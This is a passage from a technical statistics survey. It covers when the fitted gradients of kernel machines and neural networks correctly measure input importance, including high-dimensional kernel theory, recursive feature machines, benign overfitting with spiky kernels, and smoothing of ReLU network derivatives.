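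A ranking measure cannot detect some of the problems above. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so scores can rank well and still have a large upward bias. A good ranking also doesn't establish that the intervals contain the true scores. The posterior also treats the features as fixed. For a forest, this leaves out uncertainty about where the trees should split, so the intervals could be too narrow even for inputs with strong effects. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the omission and note that their forest method still outperformed BART, a Bayesian tree model that does account for that uncertainty.

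## Kernel machines when the inputs are many

The consistency theorems so far fix the number of inputs $d$ and let the number of observations $n$ grow. They are of little use to an estate agent who has 1,000 sales and 200 yes-or-no facts about each house. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions*, study kernel ridge regression in this situation by letting both numbers grow together, with

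$$n=d^{\,p+\delta}$$

for a whole number $p$ and a $\delta$ between 0 and 1. With 200 inputs, $p=1$ covers samples from 200 to 40,000. In this setting the fitted slopes converge to the slopes of a simplified version of $f$. The scores can therefore pick out relevant inputs while the predictions are still poor, but they can also miss an input that matters a great deal.

### The part of the function that the fit learns

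Suppose each input is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, independently of the others, so that each house sits at a corner of a hypercube. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products like $x_1$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_2x_3$. The degree of a product is the number of inputs in it. Different products are uncorrelated. With 200 inputs there are 200 products of degree one, 19,900 of degree two and about 1.3 million of degree three, so a thousand sales cannot determine a separate coefficient for every product of degree two.

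Kernel ridge regression has the same difficulty. Zhu and colleagues consider kernels of the form $K(x,z)=g(\langle x,z\rangle/d)$, where $\langle x,z\rangle=\sum_jx_jz_j$. If we expand $g$ as a power series, each product of degree $k$ enters the kernel with a weight of order $d^{-k}$. As with the waves in the third section, the fit keeps most of a pattern whose weight is large relative to the penalty and suppresses the rest. Ignoring constants, the share it keeps of a product of degree $k$ is

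$$\frac{n\,d^{-k}}{n\,d^{-k}+1}.$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for the ridge penalty plus the kernel's own high-degree part, which acts like an extra penalty. When $n=d^{p+\delta}$, the share is close to 1 up to degree $p$, about $d^{\delta-1}$ at degree $p+1$, and smaller at higher degrees. The regressor therefore approximates $f_{\le p}$, the sum of the terms of $f$ with degree at most $p$. Earlier work established this for predictions, whose mean squared error tends to the average square of the missing terms.

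### Scores for a truncated function

Zhu and colleagues extend the result to slopes. Let $S_j$ be the average squared derivative of $\hat f$ along input $j$ over the data, and let $f_{p+1}$ be the part of $f$ with degree exactly $p+1$. For hypercube data and any $p$,

$$S_j\approx E\bigl[(\partial_jf_{\le p})^2\bigr]+c\,d^{\,2\delta-2}\,E\bigl[(\partial_jf_{p+1})^2\bigr],$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. The second term is what the shares above predict: the fit keeps a fraction $d^{\delta-1}$ of each product of degree $p+1$, and the score squares it. (Equation (3) in the paper prints this term with the opposite sign. That must be a misprint, because the unpacked version below the equation and the formal theorem both agree with the sign used here. The other sign would also give a negative average of squares to an input that appears only at degree $p+1$.)

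An irrelevant input gets a score of order $1/d$. The extra term exceeds this when $\delta>1/2$, so inputs that appear only at degree $p+1$ begin to score noticeably higher than irrelevant ones once $n$ exceeds $d^{\,p+1/2}$, well before the regressor can use them for prediction.

The errors are much larger for relevant inputs. Relative to the score, the error is of order $d^{-\delta/2}$ or $d^{-(1-\delta)/2}$, whichever is larger. (The formal theorem gives the smaller of the two, which contradicts the surrounding discussion.) Even at the best $\delta$, the relative error is of order $d^{-1/4}$, or about 0.27 for 200 inputs, ignoring constants. The scores are therefore better for separating relevant from irrelevant inputs than for measuring how strong an effect is.

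The theorem assumes that $f$ is a polynomial whose degree stays fixed as $d$ grows. It also assumes that the inputs are independent, which the agent's 200 facts aren't.

For standard normal inputs, Hermite polynomials such as $x_1$ and $(x_1^2-1)/\sqrt2$ replace the products. The proof for this case covers only $p=1$ and $p=2$, with $\delta<1/2$, although Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for every $p$. The proof applies to exponential and polynomial kernels but not to the Laplace kernel $\exp(-\|x-z\|/\sigma)$ used in their experiments, because on normal inputs that kernel depends on more than $\langle x,z\rangle$.

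The normal case has a consequence for the choice of score. When $p=1$, the limit of $S_j$ is

$$E\bigl[(\partial_jf_{\le1})^2\bigr]=\bigl(E[\partial_jf]\bigr)^2,$$

the square of the signed average slope. Squaring the slopes does not prevent cancellation here, because with so few observations positive and negative slopes already cancel inside the fit. For $f(x)=x_1^2$ the score tends to zero, although the true average squared slope is 4. With $p=2$ the limit also includes the squared averages of the second derivatives, which brings the score for $x_1^2$ to the correct value. But $x_1^3-3x_1$, a function that Bruna and Hsu use to show the limits of simpler estimators, has an average first derivative of zero and an average second derivative of zero. Its score still tends to zero when $p=2$, and its true average squared slope is 18.

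### Correct inputs from a poor fit

The main example of Zhu and colleagues is

$$f(x)=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_1x_2x_3$$

on the hypercube with $d=200$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a Laplace kernel. With $n$ between 200 and 40,000, the theory says that the regressor learns $x_1+x_2+x_3$ and misses the cubic term. The four terms are uncorrelated and equally large, so even a perfect fit of the linear part leaves a quarter of the variance of $f$ unexplained.

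The scores nevertheless identify the right inputs, because all three also appear in the linear part. In the experiment, these inputs stood out at $n=d^{0.6}$, which is about 24 observations of 200 inputs. This fits the formula with $p=0$ and $\delta=0.6$, where a linear effect only just exceeds $1/d$.

The sizes of the scores are wrong, though. The true slope along $x_1$ is $1+x_2x_3$, whose average square is 2, while the slope of the truncated function is 1. An analyst who used the limiting score to estimate how strongly price depends on the first input would get half the correct value.

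### An interaction that the scores miss

Suppose now that buyers pay more when a house and its street are both old or both new. If $x_1$ codes the age of the house as $\pm1$ and $x_2$ does the same for the street, then $f(x)=x_1x_2$. Both inputs have a true score of 1, since $\partial_1f=x_2$ and $x_2^2=1$, and likewise for $x_2$ by symmetry.

With $n$ between $d$ and $d^2$, the fit learns only the linear part of $f$, which is zero. The only trace of either input is the extra term $c\,d^{2\delta-2}$. Since $n=d^{1+\delta}$, this equals $c\,(n/d^2)^2$. The background score of an irrelevant input is of order $1/d$, so the ratio of signal to background is of order $n^2/d^3$. For 200 inputs, setting all constants to 1:

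| Observations | Signal in the score of $x_1$ | Background | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.0006 | 0.005 | 0.13 |
| 2,828 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.063 | 0.005 | 12.5 |

With fewer than $d^{1.5}$ (about 2,828) observations, both relevant inputs score near zero and the analyst cannot tell them from the other 198. The remaining error terms in the theorem are also of order $1/d$ or smaller in this range, so they do not help distinguish the relevant inputs. At 10,000 observations the two inputs stand out clearly, but their scores are still far below the true value of 1.

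With little noise, an analyst could identify the correct pair of inputs from 100 observations by computing the correlation between each pair's product and the output. The correct pair would have a correlation near 1, while the largest of the other 19,899 correlations would be about 0.45 by chance. The failure therefore comes from the kernel, which spreads its capacity evenly over all pairs.

A near-zero score at 1,000 observations is therefore evidence that an input has no strong effect on its own, averaged over the other inputs, but it is almost no evidence about interactions. Ruling out an effect that appears only in products of three inputs would take more than $d^{2.5}$ observations, or about 570,000 for $d=200$. A score well above the background is much better evidence that an input matters than a near-zero score is that it doesn't, at least when the inputs are independent.

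These thresholds describe how the number of observations needed grows with $d$, but constants can change that number substantially. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a related method, the recursive feature machine described below, on products of two, three and four inputs out of 50. The method found the relevant inputs each time, using 500, 5,000 and 50,000 observations respectively. For these cases $d^{k-1/2}$ is about 350, 18,000 and 880,000, so the last two successes came well below the threshold. The labels had no noise, and the method repeats its fit several times, which can amplify a weak signal.

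### Reweighting and refitting

If the first fit identifies some relevant inputs, a second fit can concentrate on them. Kpotufe and colleagues did this once, with scores as weights in a distance. The iteratively reweighted kernel machine of Zhu and colleagues repeats it:

1. Give every input the weight $w_j=1$.
2. Draw a fresh sample of size $n$, multiply each input by $\sqrt{w_j}$ and fit kernel ridge regression.
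3. Set each $w_j$ to the average squared slope along input $j$ plus a small constant $\epsilon$.
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to $d$, and return to step 2.

The constant $\epsilon$ prevents any input's weight from reaching zero. An input with weight zero would drop out of the next fit, so its slope there would also be zero and it could never return. The fresh sample keeps the weights independent of the data used in the next fit, as the proof requires.

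In the cubic example, suppose that after the first fit the three relevant inputs score 1, the other 197 score $1/d=0.005$, and $\epsilon=0.014$. Rescaling then gives each relevant input a weight of about 30 and each irrelevant one about 0.6. The product $x_1x_2x_3$ now enters the kernel with weight $w_1w_2w_3/d^3$ instead of $1/d^3$, so the number of observations needed to learn it falls from the order of 8 million to the order of 300. Zhu and colleagues prove that if every relevant input already matters in $f_{\le p}$, the second fit is consistent for the whole of $f$.

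Inputs that appear only in interactions need more rounds. Consider

$$f(x)=x_1+x_2+x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3x_4.$$

The first fit finds $x_1$ and $x_2$. Once their weights are of order $d$, the kernel weight of $x_1x_2x_3$ is proportional to $w_3/d$, as it would be for an input acting alone. The next fit can therefore detect $x_3$, and a later one $x_4$. In the experiment, which had 500 inputs and at most ten rounds, the method found all four of these inputs with $n=d^{0.9}$, or about 270 observations per round.

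The leap complexity of $f$ is the largest number of new inputs that any of its products introduces, when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. In the example above, $x_1$ and $x_2$ come first and each later product adds one input, so the leap complexity is 1. The single product $x_1x_2$ introduces two inputs, so its leap complexity is 2. In $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2x_3+x_3x_4x_6$, the last term adds two new inputs. With $n$ near $d$, the method learns the first three terms and misses the last.

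Roughly $d^{L-1/2}$ observations are enough for a function of leap complexity $L$, if the number of relevant inputs grows slowly or not at all. For $x_1x_2$, which has leap complexity 2, this is again $d^{1.5}$. Reweighting does not lower the theoretical threshold for this function, because the first round leaves all the weights nearly equal.

Zhu and colleagues report that their method usually beat neural networks on artificial functions of this kind, including $x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ with 100 inputs. The comparison is a little hard to judge because the networks trained on $2n$ observations, while the kernel method drew $n$ fresh ones in each of up to ten rounds, and the paper does not make clear whether the kernel method reused them. On functions of 200 pixels from real photographs, where the inputs are correlated, the two performed about equally well.

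### Recursive feature machines

Separate weights cannot represent a direction such as $x_1+x_2$. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, use the whole averaged gradient outer product from the last section instead. (A later version appeared in *Science* in 2024.) Their recursive feature machine starts with $M=I$ and alternates two steps. It fits a kernel machine with

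$$K_M(x,z)=\exp\Bigl(-\gamma\sqrt{(x-z)^TM(x-z)}\Bigr),$$

and then replaces $M$ by

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\nabla\hat f(X_j)\,\nabla\hat f(X_j)^T.$$

Directions along which the fitted function varies a lot get more weight in the next round. Trivedi and colleagues had used the same matrix to define a distance, but without iterating.

The original algorithm has no ridge penalty, safeguard or rescaling, and it reuses the same data in every round. Zhu and colleagues found that fresh data, rescaling and a safeguard were essential for functions that the method has to learn in stages. They added all three to the recursive feature machine and tested it on the four-input function above after randomly rotating the 200 inputs. It gradually recovered the four relevant directions, but it needed more data and about 40 rounds instead of ten. Their consistency theorems cover only the version with separate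 weights, though they conjecture that many of the theorems extend to the matrix version.

On tables of real data the method does well. Three groups ran it on a collection of about 120 classification tasks, with these average accuracies in percent:

| Method | Radhakrishnan and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Boix-Adsera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | 85.4 | 85.2 | 85.1 |
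| Separate weights, reweighted repeatedly | – | 84.7 | – |
| Laplace kernel, no reweighting | 83.8 | – | 83.7 |
| Random forest | 82.0 | 80.0 | – |
| Neural network | 79.4 | 78.5 | – |

The results agree closely across groups. But about half of the method's lead over random forests comes from the Laplace kernel, which it would have even without computing gradients. Learning the matrix adds about 1.5 points, and separate weights achieve most of that gain.

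### Weight matrices in neural networks

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also claim that neural networks learn features in the same way. Let $W$ be the weight matrix of one layer. Each diagonal entry of $W^TW$ is the sum of the squared weights on one input to the layer, so a large entry means the layer amplifies that input. The neural feature ansatz is the conjecture that, in a trained network, $W^TW$ is proportional to the averaged gradient outer product of the network with respect to that layer's inputs. Later versions allow $W^TW$ to be proportional to a power of that gradient matrix instead.

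In networks trained to recognise attributes such as neckties and smiles in photographs of faces, the correlation between the two matrices in the first layer ranged from 0.97 to 0.998. Across 121 tabular datasets, networks with five hidden layers had a median correlation above 0.85.

Some agreement between the first-layer weights and the averaged outer product of the gradients is inevitable. If the network is $f(x)=h(Wx)$, where $W$ is its first layer, then by the chain rule the gradient of $f$ is $W^T\nabla h$. The averaged outer product therefore equals $W^TQW$, where $Q$ is the average of $\nabla h\,\nabla h^T$. Whatever the network has learned, $f$ has zero derivative along any direction that $W$ maps to zero. Under the ansatz, $Q$ is also close enough to a multiple of the identity that the averaged outer product is roughly proportional to $W^TW$.

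The main theorem of Radhakrishnan and colleagues proves this for networks whose later layers are random and infinitely wide, with normally distributed inputs. The first layer can be any matrix, even an untrained one, so the theorem explains how the gradients get their structure from the weights, but not how training gives the weights that structure. Their other results do cover training, but only under narrow conditions such as a single training example or a single step. Beaglehole et al. (2024), in *Feature Learning as Alignment*, explain more of the role of training by proving that the alignment arises early in training in specific high-dimensional settings.

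Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) prove in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* that in a linear network with $L$ layers, $W_1^TW_1$ equals the gradient matrix raised to the power $1/L$. The proof needs adjacent layers to be balanced, meaning that $W_lW_l^T=W_{l+1}^TW_{l+1}$. Gradient descent in the limit of tiny steps preserves balance if it holds at the start, and weight decay (a penalty on the size of the weights) creates it over time if it does not. When the layers are balanced, repeated substitution reduces the gradient matrix, $W_1^T\cdots W_L^TW_L\cdots W_1$, to $(W_1^TW_1)^L$.

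With nonlinear layers the ansatz can fail even for a perfect fit. The counterexample of Tansley and colleagues is $f(x)=\max(x_1,0)+\max(x_2,0)$, with the data spread evenly over the four quadrants. A network with two hidden units represents $f$ exactly with $W=I$, so $W^TW=I$. The slope along each input is 1 on half of the data, and both slopes are 1 on a quarter, so the gradient matrix is

$$\frac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

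No power of this matrix is proportional to the identity. Yet the Pearson correlation between the entries of the two matrices is exactly 1, because adding a constant to every entry doesn't change the correlation. The high correlations in the experiments are therefore weaker evidence for proportionality than they seem.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues construct a much larger failure. The target is $0.02\,x_1x_2+x_3x_4$, and all but one in 100,000 of the data points are at $(1,1,0,0)$. The target's slope there is non-zero only in $x_1$ and $x_2$, so they dominate the gradient matrix. But fitting the rare points, where $x_3x_4$ is by far the larger term, puts most of the network's weight on $x_3$ and $x_4$. The cosine similarity between the matrices was below 0.068 (1 would mean proportional). The data are extreme, but any score averaged over data can similarly give a low value to an input that matters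 greatly in rare cases.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues propose a replacement that must hold whenever training with weight decay has converged. At that point the derivative of the penalised loss with respect to $W$ is zero. Multiplying that equation by $W^T$ gives

$$W^TW=-\frac1{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^n(\nabla_h\ell_i)\,h_i^T,$$

where $h_i$ is the layer's input for observation $i$, $\nabla_h\ell_i$ is the gradient of that observation's loss with respect to $h_i$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay. In the example above the similarity rose to 0.994. The formula has its own weakness, which is that it correlates poorly with the weights for most of training. For one family of kernels, they also show that their matrix and the gradient matrix are sums of the same terms with different but usually similar multipliers, which may be why the ansatz so often holds.

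When researchers replaced the gradient matrix in the recursive feature machine with an alternative, average accuracy on the tabular datasets was 85.2 percent, compared with 85.1 percent with gradients. Good predictions are therefore not evidence that the gradient matrix correctly describes what a network learns. In UC San Diego's *How do neural networks learn?*, Belkin claims only that the mechanism explains "at least some" of how networks focus on some features over others.

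The same caution applies to interpreting a particular matrix. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) applies recursive feature machines to modular arithmetic, where test accuracy rises long after training accuracy is perfect. Boix-Adsera and colleagues repeated the experiment for addition modulo 61 with both versions of the algorithm. Both reached 100 percent test accuracy but learned different matrices from the same training data.

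### Reading the matrix as an explanation

The gradient matrix can still show which inputs a fitted model relies on, provided someone checks the result by altering those inputs. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to detect lipstick in photographs, with an accuracy of 90.8 percent. The diagonal entries of the matrix were largest around the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points, whereas replacing the eye region lowered it by 27.2 points. The gradients were therefore an accurate description of the model, which had learned a correlation between lipstick and the look of the eyes. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) later applied the method to the internal activations of language models.

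Beaglehole, Holzmüller, Radhakrishnan and Belkin introduced xRFM for tabular data in 2025. It divides the data with a decision tree and fits a recursive feature machine in each region. They present it as interpretable by design because each region's gradient matrix shows which columns the model uses there. The matrices describe how the fitted model responds locally to its inputs, which may not match how the true regression function responds or the effect of changing a column.

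Dividing the data also leaves fewer rows for each fit. The interaction $x_1x_2$ becomes visible at $d^{1.5}$ rows, which is about 2,800 for a table with 200 columns. A table with 10,000 rows is well above that, but a region with 2,000 rows is below it. The tree can make up for this if it splits on $x_1$, because the product is then $x_2$ in one half and $-x_2$ in the other, which a single fit detects easily. If it splits on other columns, both inputs may score near zero in every region.

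## Regressors that predict well but have wrong gradients

The first section used an invented ripple to show that a regressor can be accurate while its slopes are badly wrong. In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) constructed a kernel that produces fits with the same defect. In what statisticians call benign overfitting, the fitted function passes through every noisy data point, but its predictions still converge to the regression function.

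### A smooth kernel plus a narrow one

The kernel is a sum of two parts:

$$k(x,z)=\tilde k(x,z)+\rho\,\exp(-\|x-z\|/\gamma).$$

The kernel combines an ordinary smooth kernel $\tilde k$ with a spike of height $\rho$ and very small bandwidth $\gamma$. The estate agent fits the sale prices with this kernel and no ridge penalty, so the fitted function reproduces every price exactly.

If $\gamma$ is much smaller than the gaps between houses, each house is similar only to itself under the spiky part. The matrix of spike values between data points is then close to the identity, and the coefficients solve

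$$(\tilde{\mathbf K}+\rho I)\,\alpha=Y.$$

These are the coefficients of kernel ridge regression with the smooth kernel and $n\lambda=\rho$. The regressor is therefore this ridge fit plus a spike at each sale. At the $j$-th house the spike adds $\rho\alpha_j$, which by the same equation equals the sale's residual, the price minus the ridge prediction. Away from the data the spikes are negligible, leaving only the ridge fit.

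Haas and colleagues prove that the predictions are consistent if the outputs have a finite second moment and $\tilde k$ is universal, meaning that its functions can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. The height must satisfy $\rho_n\to0$ and $n\rho_n^4\to\infty$. (These are the usual conditions for $\lambda$, not $n\lambda$, so the definition of the kernel seems to have lost a factor of $n$.) For inputs with a bounded density, the bandwidth must satisfy, for some $\alpha>0$,

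$$\gamma_n\le\frac{n^{-(2+\alpha)/d}}{(9/4+\alpha/2)\ln n}.$$

The exponent comes from the distance between the closest pair of houses. There are about $n^2/2$ pairs, and a given pair lies within distance $r$ with probability of order $r^d$, so the smallest gap is about $n^{-2/d}$. The spikes have to be narrower than this gap. With a suitable smooth part and a well-chosen $\rho_n$, the predictions converge at the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors.

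### Why ordinary kernels cannot do this

With a fixed number of inputs, a regressor can overfit harmlessly only if it has large derivatives. The main inconsistency theorem of Haas and colleagues assumes normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$, a smooth $f$, and a kernel whose norm measures derivatives up to an order $s$ between $d/2$ and $3d/4$. It covers any function that meets two conditions:

- Its training error is below $\sigma^2$ by a fixed fraction.
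- Its norm is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest norm that fits the data exactly.

With probability approaching 1, the squared prediction error of every such function exceeds the unavoidable noise by at least a constant times $\sigma^2$.

A function that overfits must differ from $f$ by a fixed amount at a constant fraction of the data points. If it bends no more sharply than an ordinary interpolant, it also differs from $f$ over a region of volume about $1/n$ around each of those points. There are of order $n$ such regions, so the total error does not shrink. With spikes, the total error can shrink because each spike covers far less than $1/n$ of the space.

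Kernel ridge regression satisfies the norm condition whatever its penalty, and so does gradient descent stopped at any time. If the agent overfits with an ordinary kernel, her predictions therefore get worse along with her slopes, and cross-validation can detect the problem. With the spiky kernel, it does not. Ordinary kernels can also overfit benignly when the number of inputs grows with the sample. In the last section, the high-degree part of the kernel acted as an extra penalty, as the spikes do here.

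### The effect on sensitivity scores

The following calculation uses Haas and colleagues' construction but is not one of their results, since they do not study sensitivity scores. Suppose there is one input, uniform on $[0,1]$, and the smooth part of the fit equals $f$ exactly. At each of $n=1{,}000$ data points, the fit also has a triangular spike of half-width $w=n^{-3}$. The spike's height is that point's noise $\varepsilon_j$, which has standard deviation $\sigma=0.1$.

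The square of one spike integrates to $2w\varepsilon_j^2/3$. All the spikes together add

$$\tfrac23\,n\,w\,\sigma^2=\frac{2\sigma^2}{3n^2}\approx7\times10^{-9}$$

to the mean squared error, which no test of predictions would detect. The slope on the sides of a spike is $|\varepsilon_j|/w$ in size over a total width of $2w$, so each spike contributes $2|\varepsilon_j|$ to the average absolute slope, however narrow it is. The sum is

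$$2n\,E|\varepsilon|\approx2\times1{,}000\times0.08=160.$$

If the true score is 1, the fitted function's score is therefore about 161. The average squared slope rises by $2n\sigma^2/w$, or 20 billion. The signed average slope does not change, because every spike falls as much as it rises.

However, the agent would rarely see the 160 if she computed the score on new houses. The spikes cover only $2nw$, or two millionths, of the range. With 1,000 new inputs there is a 99.8 percent chance that none of them lands on a spike, and then the score is exactly right. At the training points the situation is reversed. A triangular spike has no derivative at its peak, and the slopes just to either side are about 80 million on average. Software that returns one of those two slopes will produce a score of that size. (A rounded spike would be flat at its very top, so the gradient there would be correct,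 but it would be wrong a tiny distance away.)

With more inputs the averages suffer less. Take spikes of half-width $n^{-3/d}$, which corresponds to $\alpha=1$ in the theorem without the logarithm. A spike's slopes are of order $1/w$ and its volume is of order $w^d$, which gives these growth rates:

| Inputs $d$ | Slope on a spike | Added to average absolute slope | Added to average squared slope |
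|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $n^3$ | $n$ | $n^4$ |
| 2 | $n^{3/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n$ |
| 3 | $n$ | $n^{-1}$ | constant |
| 4 | $n^{3/4}$ | $n^{-5/4}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |

With two or more inputs, the average absolute slope over the whole population converges despite the spikes, because the volume the spikes cover shrinks faster than their slopes grow. The average squared slope converges only with four or more inputs. Slopes close to the training points are badly wrong in every row, so an agent who suspects overfitting should compute her scores on houses she did not use for the fit.

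A finite difference avoids most of the error, even at the training points. With a step of $t=0.01$ in the one-input example, both predictions nearly always fall between spikes. The expected error of one prediction is $nwE|\varepsilon|$, about $8\times10^{-8}$. Dividing by the step gives an error of about $8\times10^{-6}$ in the score, compared with 160 for exact derivatives. Kpotufe and colleagues use steps comparable to a bandwidth, so their score would work well here. The exception is data recorded on a coarse grid, such as whole square metres, where a step can land exactly on the spike at another training point.

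### Spikes in a neural network

A neural network applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to the output of each of its units. The most common choice in the theory is ReLU, which returns $\max(x,0)$. Haas and colleagues transferred their spikes to networks by adding a small wave to it:

$$\max(x,0)+\sqrt\gamma\,\sin\!\left(\sqrt{2/\gamma}\;x+\pi/4\right),\qquad \gamma=1/5000.$$

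The wave changes the activation by at most 0.014, but its slope reaches $\sqrt\gamma\cdot\sqrt{2/\gamma}=\sqrt2$ for every $\gamma$. This is larger than the slope of ReLU, which is 0 or 1.

They trained networks with one hidden layer of 20,000 units on 15 noisy points from a circle. The network with the modified activation fitted all 15 points with sharp spikes and predicted almost as well as possible. Removing the wave from the activation while keeping the learned weights leaves the smooth part, a ReLU network that shows the signal without the spikes. Anyone who wants gradients could differentiate this part instead.

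The ordinary ReLU network also fitted the 15 points, but it bent too gently between them and predicted poorly. For infinitely wide ReLU networks, which behave like kernel methods, Haas and colleagues prove that overfitting is inconsistent when the number of input variables is fixed. Their work is therefore not evidence that ordinary networks can predict well and still have spikes. It also doesn't settle what happens in networks that learn features during training, since both the theory and the experiment stay close to the kernel setting.

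### Derivatives of ReLU networks

Ordinary ReLU networks have a different problem. They are continuous and piecewise linear, so their first derivatives are constant on each piece and their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Fan, Wang and Zhao (2024) point out in *Conditional nonparametric variable screening by neural factor regression* that this holds whatever function the network has learned.

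If price depends on the product $x_1x_2$, the mixed second derivative of $f$ is 1 everywhere. The mixed derivative of any ReLU network is zero almost everywhere, however well the network predicts, so an analyst who used it to look for interactions would never find one. The network's first derivatives can still converge to the true ones, for example if its linear pieces join points on the curve of a smooth function and become ever shorter. But accurate predictions do not guarantee that the pieces are arranged this way.

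Fan and colleagues use a sawtooth function to show that accurate predictions don't guarantee accurate gradients. Let $\zeta$ be the tent function on $[0,1]$, which rises linearly from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and falls back to 0. Applying $\zeta$ $L$ times in succession gives a function with $2^L$ linear segments of slope $\pm2^L$. Multiplying this function by $2/2^L$ reduces its height to $2^{1-L}$ and its slope to $\pm2$ on every segment. As $L$ grows, the rescaled function converges to zero, but its slope remains $\pm2$.

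Unlike the first section's ripple, the sawtooth also shows that a deep network can oscillate many times with few units. Ten layers of three units each can produce 1,024 segments with a height of 0.002, and each additional layer doubles the number of segments.

This proves that such networks exist but doesn't establish that training produces them. Fan and colleagues state that some networks approximate both a function and its derivatives well, but they argue that fitting noisy values doesn't guarantee getting one of those networks.

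### Smoothing the fitted function

Their remedy is to smooth the network after fitting it. To estimate the slope along input $j$, they average the fitted function over a window of radius $h$ along that input, using a smooth weight $K$, and differentiate the average:

$$\hat g^{\,s}_j(x)=\frac1h\int_{-1}^1\hat g(x-ah\,e_j)\,K'(a)\,da.$$

The formula contains only values of the network, so the analyst never differentiates the network itself. Fan and colleagues approximate the integral with 100 evaluations per point. (Averaging the gradients of an image classifier over noisy copies of an image is a close relative of this operation.)

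The guarantee applies to any regressor. If its root mean squared error is $r$, the smoothed slope has an error of at most

$$\frac{c\,r}{h}+\text{bias},$$

where $c$ depends on $K$ and the bias is the difference between the true slope and its own average over the window. If the slopes of $f$ are Lipschitz, the bias is of order $h$. Choosing $h=\sqrt r$ then gives a slope error of order $\sqrt r$, as in the curvature inequality. The difference is that the inequality needed a bound on the regressor's curvature, and smoothing needs none.

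For the weight that Fan and colleagues use in their simulations, the proof gives $c\approx2.1$ when the inputs are uniform. The ripple $\sin(n^2x)/n$ with $n=1{,}000$ has slopes of up to 1,000. Smoothing it with $h=\sqrt{1/1{,}000}\approx0.03$ reduces the root mean square of these slopes to less than 0.05, not counting the bias.

One step of the proof assumes, beyond the stated conditions, that the average squared error at the shifted inputs is no larger than the average at the data. This is true up to a constant if the density changes by at most a constant factor over a distance $h$ along input $j$. It can fail if the shift produces houses that do not exist, because accurate predictions for houses on the market do not constrain the network's values elsewhere. The theorem excludes a strip of width $h$ at each end of the input's range, but when the inputs are dependent, a shift can also leave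 the support in the middle of the range.

For networks, the bound gives rates that depend on the structure of $f$. Fan and colleagues assume that $f$ is a composition of simpler functions, each with its own smoothness $\beta$ and number of inputs $p$, and let $\kappa$ be the smallest ratio $\beta/p$ among them. Up to logarithmic factors, the value error is of order $n^{-\kappa/(2\kappa+1)}$. (They also have a further term because they first compress many inputs into a few factors.) If every component has two inputs and smoothness 2, then $\kappa=1$, the value error is of order $n^{-1/3}$ and the smoothed slope error is of order $n^{-1/6}$. These are Stone's rates for two inputs, however many inputs $f$ has in total.

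### Choosing the window and testing a slope

The analyst still has to choose $h$ without observing any slopes. Fan and colleagues suggest splitting the data into, say, five parts. They fit one network to four parts and another to the fifth, then choose the $h$ that brings the first network's smoothed slopes closest to the second's raw slopes. Unlike cross-validation on predictions, this method selects $h$ for accurate slopes. But the raw slopes come from a network trained on only a fifth of the data, and the comparison cannot detect a bias that both networks share.

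Fan and colleagues mainly want to test whether an input has any effect, given the factors. As the fourth section explained, a signed average can miss an effect like $x^2$, and a squared score has no usable normal distribution when the effect is zero. They instead average $e^{ts}-1$ over the data, where $s$ is the smoothed slope and $t$ is a fixed number. If the input has no effect, the estimated slopes are small and $e^{ts}-1$ is close to $ts$, so the statistic behaves like a signed average and is asymptotically normal after a correction for bias. If the slopes vary around zero, the average is positive because the exponential curves upwards. The method requires the squared error of the smoothed slopes to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

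They tested this on simulated data with 512 observations, 400 inputs and an effect of the form $x^2/4$, using ReLU networks with five hidden layers. The table gives the share of 500 runs in which one version of the test, with the bias correction and a nominal false-positive rate of 5 percent, reported an effect:

| Window radius $h$ | No true effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 88% |
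| 1.0 | 7% | 83% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 76% |
| 2.0 | 5% | 70% |

Wider windows brought the false positives down to the intended rate but made real effects harder to detect. The simulation is good evidence that smoothing helps the test, but it does not measure how accurate the individual slopes were.

### Penalising the gradient during training

The alternative is to control the slopes while fitting. Ding, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Deep Sobolev Regression*, minimise

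$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\bigl(Y_j-f(X_j)\bigr)^2+\lambda\cdot\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\|\nabla f(Z_i)\|^2$$

over a class of networks. The points $Z_i$ need no outputs, so the agent could include houses that have never been sold. The activation is $\max(x,0)^2$, which has a continuous first derivative, unlike ReLU.

If $f$ has $s\ge2$ continuous derivatives, the root mean squared error of the gradient is of order $n^{-s/(2(d+4s))}$, up to logarithms, when the penalty can be computed exactly. The conditions are:

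- The noise has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and $f$ and the networks are bounded.
- The density of the $Z_i$ is within constant factors of the density of the $X_i$, and its logarithm has a square-integrable gradient.
- The slope of $f$ perpendicular to the boundary is zero at the boundary of the input region.
- The network has of order $n^{d/(d+4s)}$ non-zero weights and about $\log n$ layers, and the fit is an exact minimiser over averages of such networks.
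- The penalty $\lambda$ is of order $n^{-s/(d+4s)}$, up to logarithms, which is larger than the best penalty for predictions.

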